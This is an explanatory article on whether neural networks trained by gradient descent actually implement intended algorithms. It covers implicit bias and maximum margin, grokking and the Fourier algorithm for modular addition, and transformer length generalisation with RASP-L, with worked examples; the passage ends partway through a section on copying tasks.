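# Whether gradient descent finds weights that implement an algorithm

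## What it means for a trained network to implement an algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers rarely choose the weights themselves. A computer starts from random values and changes them in small steps until the network gives the right answers on a set of training examples. Some tasks also have an algorithm, an exact method that gives the right answer on every input, such as adding two long numbers digit by digit or counting up from one number to another. A network of suitable size can often carry out such an algorithm if its weights have the right values. Fitting the training examples does not guarantee that training has found those values, because many different sets of weights fit the same examples.

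For example, a network with two weights can take a point in the plane, multiply each coordinate by its own weight, add the results, and output +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its training set has four points, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with the label +1, and their negatives (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) with the label −1. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the second coordinate, classify all four correctly, as do (0, 1), which ignore the first, and (1, 1), which use both. These weights disagree on the new point (2, −1), where (1, 0) and (1, 1) give +1 and (0, 1) gives −1, and the training set provides no reason to prefer either answer.

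Large networks have much more of the same freedom. Levine (2026) recounts in *Math for AI Safety* that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, including random labels. Most networks in use are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than the training examples can determine.

### Loss, gradient descent and seeds

Training scores the network's weights with the loss, a single number that falls as the network's answers on the training examples get closer to the right ones. Gradient descent computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. The procedure has no access to the algorithm someone may have had in mind when collecting the examples.

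Changing only the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, can change what the network ends up computing, because the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to count from one number to another in sequences of at most 30 numbers. They trained 250 networks at each model size, identical except for the seed, and tested them on sequences of length 60. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that kept counting correctly and a group that did not. About a quarter of the two-layer networks failed at length 60, as did every one-layer network, although the one-layer networks were all nearly perfect at length 30.

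Those longer sequences are out of distribution, meaning the training data did not contain sequences like them. Giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but fails outside it, and the one-layer counting networks must have learned some shortcut.

### Expressible, learnable, and computed by the same steps

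An algorithm is expressible by a network if some setting of the weights computes it. The most direct way to show this is to produce the weights, either by working them out on paper or by compiling a program into weights. Neither method involves training. An algorithm is learnable if training from a random start on the available data finds weights that compute it.

The standard example of the gap is parity, the function that determines whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) explains that some weights let a transformer with layer normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside each layer) compute parity, but transformers fail to learn it in practice.

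Whether a network learns an algorithm depends on the training procedure as well as the network. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) studies a shallow transformer trained to recognise the "occurrence language", in which membership depends on whether a target symbol occurs in the input. One update to the attention weights (the part that combines information from different positions) followed by training of the output layer provably fails for some target symbol. Training either part alone also fails. Training the output layer both before and after the attention update succeeds. The network and the task are the same in every case, so the difference cannot come from what the network is able to express. There is no general theory of which such languages a transformer can learn by gradient descent.

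A trained network that gives the right answer on every input may still compute it by different steps than the intended ones. Consider XOR, the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One program computes "a or b" and "a and b", then checks that the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a and not b" and "b and not a", then checks whether either is true. The two programs always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values. Networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it, can also differ in this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that some of these networks use a procedure it calls the Clock, others use one it calls the Pizza, and others use something more complicated.

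What would it take for a network to follow the steps of one program and not the other? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give a definition. One first picks out a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and then a mapping τ that translates the activity of those neurons into values of the algorithm's variables. The mapping is consistent if

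τ(one stage of the network applied to h) = one stage of the algorithm applied to τ(h)

for the neural activity h at every stage. In words, running the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then running the algorithm. A related test uses interventions: change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the matching change inside the network, and check that the two outputs still agree.

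When two algorithms agree only on the training distribution, which one the network implements determines its output on all other inputs. The distinction matters mainly to someone who wants to understand the network if the algorithms agree on every possible input.

### Evidence, and what it can miss

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data is close to useless for this purpose because, as Levine points out, two mechanisms that give the same outputs on data from that source will get the same score. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a test set of this kind. They were also tested on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited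 the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these pairs, their scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

Out-of-distribution tests expose such differences easily, and a clear failure shows that the network does not compute the intended function. A pass is weaker evidence, because any test covers only a limited range of inputs. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers to report the first bit of the input, and the networks learned this reliably at moderate lengths. Yet they also prove that almost every setting of the weights fails at this task once the inputs are long enough, in the sense that the network no longer answers with a fixed margin of confidence. The networks that passed must therefore fail in this sense at some length beyond those tested.

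Researchers can look for an algorithm's steps directly in the weights or the activity they produce, but they risk finding an algorithm because they were looking for it. A value that can be predicted from the neurons' activity may only be correlated with what the network uses, so researchers overwrite that activity and check whether the output changes. More than one explanation can still pass this test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network, and both matched perfectly in many different places.

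It is unclear how far this applies to larger networks with harder tasks. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, but it rose steeply with network size. At the least, an algorithm's fit to a network's internals is weak evidence that the network implements it until someone has tested the alternatives. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, go further, arguing that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying it.

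Trained weights can be compared with weights that a person or a compiler has set to implement a known algorithm. The hand-set weights show that the network can express the algorithm. They also make it easier to ask whether the trained weights have a higher loss, whether they are smaller, and whether training that starts from the hand-set weights moves away from them. A difference between the two sets of weights doesn't by itself show that the networks compute different functions, since swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes many weights but not the function. Training may also have found a different correct algorithm.

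Proving that a network is equivalent to an algorithm gives the strongest guarantee about its answers. If there are few possible inputs, running the network on all of them is a proof. For a network that adds modulo p, there are only p² pairs of numbers to check. If inputs can be any length, the proof has to come from analysing the weights, usually for an idealised network that does arithmetic without rounding. Even if a proof shows that two functions agree, they may compute their answers in different steps. A proof may also be about something other than the trained network. Levine notes that, for the algorithms found in networks that learn modular addition and similar operations, the algorithm's correctness is a theorem, while the claim that trained networks implement it is an empirical finding.

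### Implicit bias and the maximum margin

Gradient descent has an implicit bias, which is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though nothing in the loss favors them. The simplest proved case covers the kind of two-weight network described above. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives the proof and is the source of the four training points used there.

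The setting is linearly separable data, which means that a straight line through the origin (or a flat surface, in more dimensions) separates the +1 points from the −1 points. Let m be the network's weighted sum for an example, multiplied by the example's label, so that m is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss of that example is log(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making the weights larger for as long as it runs. Multiplying both weights by ten changes no answers, though, because the answers depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

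The margin of a direction is the smallest m over the training examples when the weight vector has length 1, or in geometric terms the distance from the dividing line to the nearest point. For (1, 0) the margin is 0.5. For the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 it is √2, about 1.41, and no other direction does better. Soudry and colleagues proved that on any linearly separable data, from any starting weights and with a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

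w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example an m of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The first term takes over, and the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ, the maximum-margin direction.

If training has reached the weights (5, 0), the point (0.5, 1.5) has m = 2.5 and the point (1.5, 0.5) has m = 7.5. Each point moves the weights in its own direction in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.076 for the first point and 0.00055 for the second, a ratio of roughly 137. (By symmetry, the two negative points contribute the same updates.) The next step is therefore almost entirely along (0.5, 1.5), which raises the second weight three times as much as the first. The second weight keeps growing faster until the two are equal, and from then on the updates add up to a step along the diagonal. With more points in the data,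 the influence of those far from the boundary shrinks exponentially, and the nearest points determine the direction of the weights.

For every seed, gradient descent therefore ends in the direction (1, 1), which classifies the disputed point (2, −1) as +1. If the person who labelled the data used only the second coordinate, training finds the wrong rule.

Convergence is very slow. For almost all data sets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. A network can therefore keep changing long after it has fitted every example. The practical effect varies. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained, the training error was already 0.07% after 400 passes through the data, and the error on new images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9% by the 4,000th pass.

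The result also depends on the training procedure and the loss. When they stretched one coordinate of their data twentyfold and trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, the weights fitted all the examples but settled in a different direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the maximum-margin result fails for losses that fall off too slowly as m grows.

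The theory is weaker for deep networks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys extensions to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Once the loss is small enough, training drives these networks towards points that satisfy necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but those points may not even be local optima. The results don't cover networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Transformers have skip connections, so the theorem illustrates what an explanation by implicit bias looks like but doesn't guarantee what a transformer will learn.

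### Measures of simplicity

Researchers often sum up implicit bias by saying that training favours simple functions. But "simple" has several meanings, which can pick out different solutions even when a network has only two weights. Suppose such a network's only training example requires it to output 2 on the input (1, 2). The solution with the smallest L2 norm, which squares the weights before adding them up, is (0.4, 0.8). The solution with the smallest L1 norm, which adds their absolute values, is (0, 1). On the input (1, 0), the first solution outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. Training can favour either norm. In one simple network that Vardi describes, where each effective weight is a difference of two squares, very small starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest L1 norm, and very large ones lead to the solution with the smallest L2 norm.

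Researchers have also used margin to explain modular addition. For a linear classifier, maximizing the margin at a fixed L2 norm is the same problem as minimizing the norm at a fixed margin. The remaining measures apply to the function or the program rather than to the weights. Polynomial degree, used for Boolean functions, is the largest number of input bits multiplied together in one term when the function is written as a polynomial. Description length, a natural measure for counting languages, is the length of the shortest description in some chosen code. The number of sequential steps is the number of operations that must run one after another, which is limited in a transformer because it has a fixed number of layers.

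Parity is simple by some of these measures and complex by others. It can be described in one short sentence, but its degree is as high as a function of that many bits can have, because with the bits written as +1 and −1 it is the product of all of them. A program that reads the bits one by one needs as many sequential steps as there are bits, while one that combines them in pairs needs far fewer. A weighted sum with a thousand arbitrary coefficients is the opposite, with degree 1 and a very long description. The failure of transformers on parity is therefore some evidence for a bias towards low degree, and it counts against the idea that training favours the shortest program.

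## Modular addition, where training finds a general algorithm

Modular addition is the best-studied task on which training finds a general algorithm. It adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Hours on a clock face add up modulo 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. If both numbers lie between 0 and p − 1, there are p² possible pairs, which fill a p-by-p table. Researchers train a network on some of the cells and test it on the rest.

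The network receives each number from 0 to p − 1 as a separate symbol, with no indication that the symbols are numbers. Each symbol has its own embedding, a list of adjustable values that represents it inside the network. The network then computes a score for every possible answer c and outputs the answer with the highest score.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. One network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it had very little success on the held-out cells until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy on them. They called this grokking, a rise in test accuracy that comes long after the network has fitted the training examples.

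The delay depends on how much of the table is in the training set. On another task, combining reorderings of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rise roughly together. With weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most of the other changes they tried.

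In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss vary with weight size. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. So the delay comes from the training set-up, and a network can reach the general solution without it.

### The algorithm in the trained weights

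In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer computes after it has grokked addition modulo 113. The model had trained on 30% of the addition table. It performs three steps for each of a few whole numbers k, called frequencies.

1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. This places the numbers around a circle, each one k/p of a turn after the one before.
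2. The middle layers multiply these values together and combine them using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is the point on the circle that belongs to a + b.
3. The output layer gives each answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) and adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

For a prime p, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer. The network can compute the remainder without a separate step because p steps around the circle always make a whole number of turns.

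Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The ordinary sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With k = 1, the numbers sit in order around the circle, 51.4 degrees apart. The angles of 3 and 5 are 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, which add up to 411.4 degrees. That is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
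| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours 0 and 2 by 0.38. Adding k = 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because the numbers come in a different order around the second circle and the close rivals on one circle are far away on the other. (There are only three frequencies to choose from here, since k and p − k give the same cosine.)

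Using several frequencies helps much more when p is large. For p = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, these five give a lead of 2.41.

There is good evidence that the network computes its answers this way. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores (one for every combination of a, b and c). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the sum leaves out had made the predictions slightly worse. Deleting the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

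### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* calls this procedure the Clock. It requires the network to multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, which attention can do. The alternative, the Pizza, starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*.

In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint for 3 and 5 lies 0.62 from the centre of the circle, in the direction of 205.7 degrees. The numbers 0 and 1 also add up to 1 modulo 7, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, 0.90 from the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily.

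The Pizza is weak for pairs whose midpoint lies very close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Its score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is 1 for the pair (4, 4) but only 0.22 for (2, 6), although both pairs sum to 1 modulo 7. Other frequencies give low scores for other pairs. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that one Pizza network with p = 59 had an accuracy of 32.8% when only one circle was kept and 91.4% with three.

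Whether the Pizza or the Clock appeared seemed to depend on the architecture. Networks with fixed, uniform attention had the output pattern of the Pizza, and networks with ordinary learned attention had that of the Clock. Between these two designs, the pattern changed fairly sharply, and the change came at a higher level of attention when the layers were wider.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They took one published network of each type and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc of midpoints expected of the Pizza. Among hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable by their measures from those with learned attention. They conclude that the pure Clock is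 possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument relies on a model in which each first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons that do contain such products, so the disagreement is partly about which formula fits the neurons better. The earlier measurements also still hold. The strength of the right answer's score depends heavily on a − b in the original Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. I would not treat the question as closed, but it concerns only the intermediate steps, since both kinds of network get the whole table right.

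Many networks fit neither description neatly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs had embeddings that passed a test for circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve. The test required each of the four main directions in the embeddings to follow almost exactly one frequency, so a network could fail it and still compute with waves.

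### What recurs in other group operations

Modular addition is a group operation, a way of combining two things in which every combination can be undone. Applying two reorderings to a list, one after the other, is also a group operation. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn all group operations by one method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount the proposal and the dispute that followed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*.

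The proposed method represents each element as a matrix and combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds their angles. But Stander and colleagues (2024) found neurons that detect cosets in networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions. A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. Modulo 6, for example, the cosets of the group {0, 3} are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. If a network identifies the answer's coset for several smaller groups, only one answer is left. Power and colleagues had already seen a sign of this, because the output weights of one of their networks clustered by coset.

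McCracken and colleagues argue that the same idea covers modular addition. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5, it must be 11. This is an instance of the Chinese remainder theorem, and the sets of numbers with a given remainder are called cosets. A prime p has no useful cosets, but a neuron with one frequency is active on a block of numbers that are neighbours on its circle. Blocks from a few different circles usually share only the right answer. On this view, Clocks, Pizzas and coset detectors are all versions of one abstract algorithm. Because this description is so broad, it gives less detail about the steps inside any particular network.

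It does lead to a testable prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving a lead of more than 0.4. For p = 10,000, eight are enough for a lead of more than 0.8. In their experiments, transformers and other networks with trainable embeddings followed this logarithmic pattern, and it made little difference whether p was prime.

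Networks trained from different seeds all use waves, but the frequencies vary. The number of frequencies depends mostly on the architecture. A network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs usually learns every frequency, and adding layers or trainable embeddings cuts the number sharply. Chughtai and colleagues found that for reorderings, too, the matrices a network learns and the order in which it learns them differ from run to run.

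### Why training produces waves

A lookup table would fit the training examples just as well as waves do. One explanation for why training finds waves is that it favors a large margin, which is the smallest lead of the right answer over any wrong one, with the size of the weights held fixed. As the previous section described, gradient descent on a linear classifier provably converges to the direction with the largest margin.

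The example with p = 7 shows which solution this favours. Suppose the coefficients on the cosines must add up to 1. The smallest lead over a wrong answer is then 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with an equal split between two, and 1.17 with an equal split among all three, which is the maximum. For each frequency, the lead over the six wrong answers averages 7/6, or about 1.17, so any mixture has the same average, and the smallest lead can't exceed it. An equal split among all three frequencies reaches this limit because it gives every wrong answer the same score.

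Morwani and colleagues proved that, for actual networks with one hidden layer, the largest margin requires neurons at every frequency. That matches the one-hidden-layer networks with fixed inputs, but a transformer that uses five of the 56 frequencies is well short of the largest margin. The proof also uses a non-standard measure of weight size. Margin therefore accounts for the waves better than for how many of them a given network learns.

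Why five particular frequencies and not five others? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved that the starting weights decide this within each neuron. Their proof covers a two-layer network whose neurons square their input, trained on the complete table from very small weights. Any list of p weights can be written as a sum of waves, so each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the mismatch between their phases, which is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase. Early in training,

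dα/dt ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

and D moves towards zero. No other frequency appears in these equations, so the competition is a race in which the runners do not get in each other's way. But growth speeds up with size, which turns a small head start into a large one. Suppose two waves are both in phase, with α = √2 · β, and one starts out 10% larger than the other. By the time the larger wave has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has only grown tenfold.

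The equations are also the same for every k, so no frequency has a built-in advantage. He et al. show that, while the weights are small, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the average lead of the right answer. That average does not depend on the frequency, so the random seed determines which frequency wins. They prove that if the frequencies start at equal size, the one with the smallest mismatch wins. In their experiments, a larger starting size also helps.

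*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data, whereas this analysis assumes them because earlier researchers had already found them. If the first number is fixed at x, the answer is always the second number shifted by x. Waves are the patterns that all these shifts leave essentially intact, because shifting a wave around the circle changes its phase but not its frequency. The main part of the gradient acts on the weights through these shifts, so each wave grows or shrinks without mixing with the others. For another operation, XOR, the same method predicted the frequency that later appeared in experiments.

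### Weight decay against memorisation

The analysis of the complete table leaves out memorisation, since there are no held-out cells on which a lookup table could fail. When part of the table is missing, weight decay matters a great deal. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking by circuit efficiency. A circuit is more efficient when it produces larger scores for the same weight norm. Memorising each additional cell requires a larger weight norm, while the Fourier algorithm needs the same norm however many cells are in the training set. With enough data, the Fourier algorithm fits the examples with a smaller norm than memorisation does, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards it.

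This account predicts two unusual effects. If a network that has grokked continues training on too few examples, the lookup table becomes more efficient than the general algorithm, and test accuracy should fall ("ungrokking"). If the training set is close to the size at which the two are equally efficient, test accuracy should rise late and only part of the way ("semi-grokking"). The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Varma and colleagues observed both.

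Wang and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in a network trained on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels, including the random ones, and got 0% on the held-out cells. A small amount of weight decay gave nearly perfect accuracy on the memorised random labels and the held-out cells. With five times as much, the network generalised well but no longer reproduced the random labels, and doubling that kept training from converging. Weight decay acts as a threshold for each neuron in this network. Most neurons shrink towards zero, and those that grow have weights dominated by one frequency.

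Explicit weight decay isn't always necessary for grokking, though. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but Power and colleagues saw it in their million-step run, which had no weight decay. In such cases, instabilities in the optimiser may have an effect similar to weight decay. The efficiency account probably explains most of the grokking that researchers have studied, but not all of it.

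Success also depends on settings unrelated to the task. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on a fifth of the table for p = 97. Four out of five two-layer networks generalised within 400,000 steps, one of them only at step 212,000. None of five four-layer networks did. These had not even fitted the training examples, so they had not memorised them either. With a different learning rate, weaker weight decay and wider layers, all five four-layer networks generalised. Training finds the algorithm reliably under suitable settings, but researchers usually have to search for them.

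### Structure before the jump in accuracy

Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm forms gradually, even though test accuracy rises suddenly. Throughout training, they measured the loss with only the key frequencies left in and again with those frequencies taken out. The network first memorises the training examples. The Fourier circuit then grows while test accuracy is still poor, and accuracy jumps only in a third phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), in studies of modular addition the circle typically appears in the last layer before it settles in the embeddings.

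*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) tested how much of the algorithm is present early in training. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 97, some from data that included random labels. Their input weights formed nearly square waves, which jump between two values, whereas earlier studies had found smooth waves. For each neuron, Swaroop read off the strongest frequency and its phases, then replaced the weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phases.

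When 30% of the training labels were random, the trained networks scored 0.40% on held-out pairs, which is below chance, but their idealised copies scored 95.8%. Copies made from networks that had only just fitted their training examples, well before any grokking, also reached substantial accuracy. Swaroop ruled out the replacement procedure as the source of the answers by also applying it to random weights.

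The 95.8% figure is the accuracy of repaired versions of networks that never grokked, and the repair relied on already knowing that the weights should be waves. The original networks had the frequencies and phases in their weights, but their output was useless on new pairs. Later training in a successful run mostly makes this signal clean enough to determine the answer.

### Changing the learning rule

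Most of these networks were trained by similar methods, so the Fourier algorithm could be a peculiarity of those methods. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared a wide range of learning rules, each made up of a method for computing every neuron's learning signal and an optimiser that turns the signals into weight changes. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained on 60% of the table for addition modulo 31.

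Every rule fitted the training examples, but some went no further. Standard gradients led to grokking with Adam and eight other optimisers. Feedback alignment, which sends the learning signal back through fixed random weights, only memorised. So did a rule that keeps just the sign of each gradient component. Wherever a network did grok, the checks pointed to the same Fourier computation. (They also spoke against the Pizza, which is hard to square with the conclusion of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues.)

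The rules differed in how many neurons shared the work. If aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

which equals 100 if a hundred neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none. Standard training with Adam used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Seven other optimisers used between about 120 and 157. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a signal of the same size, the number rose to 254, and test accuracy slipped from 99.8% to 97.6%.

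The reason again involves weight decay. A neuron stays in use if its learning signal is large relative to the decay on its weights, and under Adam many neurons receive too weak a signal. They drop out after the network fits the training examples but before it generalises.

These differences have practical effects, even though the algorithm is the same. When neurons with the smallest outgoing weights were deleted first, the concentrated network kept more than 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the evenly spread one. The evenly spread network performed better when neurons were deleted at random. The concentrated network also learned subtraction faster, in 640 epochs (passes through the training set) compared with 1,540, largely by using its idle neurons. So the learning rule's implicit bias affects whether a network generalises and how it distributes the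 computation, but in these experiments it did not lead to a different general algorithm.

Changing the type of network also has little effect. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator that is given pictures of two letters, each standing for a number from 0 to 22, and trained to draw the letter for their sum. This network grokked too, and its internal values matched the same trigonometric identities.

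### What "general" means here

The held-out pairs come from the same small table as the training pairs. With p = 113 and 30% of the table used for training, every number appears about 34 times as the first input and 34 times as the second. The network is therefore tested on new combinations of numbers it has already seen, which Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku. A number that never appeared in training would have an untrained embedding, and the network could not place it on the circle. A network trained modulo 113 also cannot add modulo 127. Its algorithm is general in that it is right for all p² pairs, but it does not extrapolate to longer or larger inputs.

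Some held-out pairs are not entirely new, because a + b = b + a. A network may get (5, 3) right because it has memorised (3, 5). During the memorisation phase, the network studied by He et al. was right on held-out pairs whose swapped partner was in the training set and failed on the rest. The same effect probably explains why test accuracy in Manir and Rupa's study stayed at about 19.9% before grokking. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. Their network adds the two embeddings together, so it cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a), and about a fifth of the held-out pairs have a swapped partner in the training set.

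Swapping the inputs can't explain near-perfect accuracy, however, because Kim and colleagues always kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the train-test split, and their network still generalised.

Other tables of the same size are much harder to learn. Power and colleagues also trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. The networks memorised the training examples but never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table. A bias towards short descriptions would not explain the difference, because this formula is only slightly longer than x + y. With addition, unlike this polynomial, increasing one input by 1 always moves the answer by the same amount. Wang and colleagues derive the waves from this property.

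## Which programs transformers learn well enough to run on longer inputs

How well a transformer handles inputs longer than any it trained on depends heavily on the task. Transformers can learn to sort longer lists, but they fail to copy longer strings of a's and b's. One way to predict which tasks a transformer will handle at longer lengths is to check how short a program for each task would be in a language whose operations match those of a transformer.

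### How a transformer handles longer inputs

A transformer represents each symbol of its input (a token) as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a fixed number of layers. Each layer starts with attention, which computes a query, a key and a value from each position's list. For each position, the layer averages the values from that position and all earlier ones, giving more weight to values whose keys better match the position's query, and adds the result to the position's list. A small feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. The transformer writes an answer one token at a time, appending each token to the input before running again.

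A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so its computation is defined for inputs of any length, but it can still go wrong on long ones. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so if the right position scores 5 points higher than every other, it gets 75% of the attention among 50 positions but only 13% among 1,000.

Most transformers also need a position encoding, which represents each token's position in the input. Often this is a separate learned vector for each position. If no training input has more than 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 never gets trained, and the network may fail on longer inputs for that reason alone. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, ruled out this cause by filling a long context window with several examples and shifting them at random, which trained all the vectors.

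### RASP and the conjecture

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. As *Tracr* (2023) explains, some RASP operations change each entry of a sequence separately, like a feed-forward network, and others move information between positions, like attention. The attention-like operations select positions by a rule, such as "same token as here", and average the values there. For example, RASP can compute the running share of b's in b a b b by selecting all positions so far and averaging 1 for each b and 0 for each a, which gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. RASP has no loops, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

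Transformers can express many RASP programs that are hard for them to learn, so Zhou, Bradley and colleagues defined a restricted version called RASP-L. Values other than positions must be small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. The researchers reason that position vectors that support halving on inputs of length 20 have no natural extension to length 50.

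Zhou et al. (2023) conjectured that a transformer trained until it fits its data is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. One transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short program for the task must exist in the language RASP-L, and the training data must rule out any shorter program that is right only on the training lengths. Parity, for example, may fail the second condition, because it has no known short RASP-L program. The conjecture is based on a simple model of implicit bias, a simplicity bias in which training finds the shortest RASP-L program that fits the examples.

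### Copying with and without repeats

Small changes to a copying task can matter a lot. Suppose the input is a c d b and no token occurs twice. Once the network has written "a c", it can find the c in the input and output the token after it, d. This procedure only needs to match equal tokens and move forward one position, so it works on inputs of any length. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads, and transformers learn them readily.

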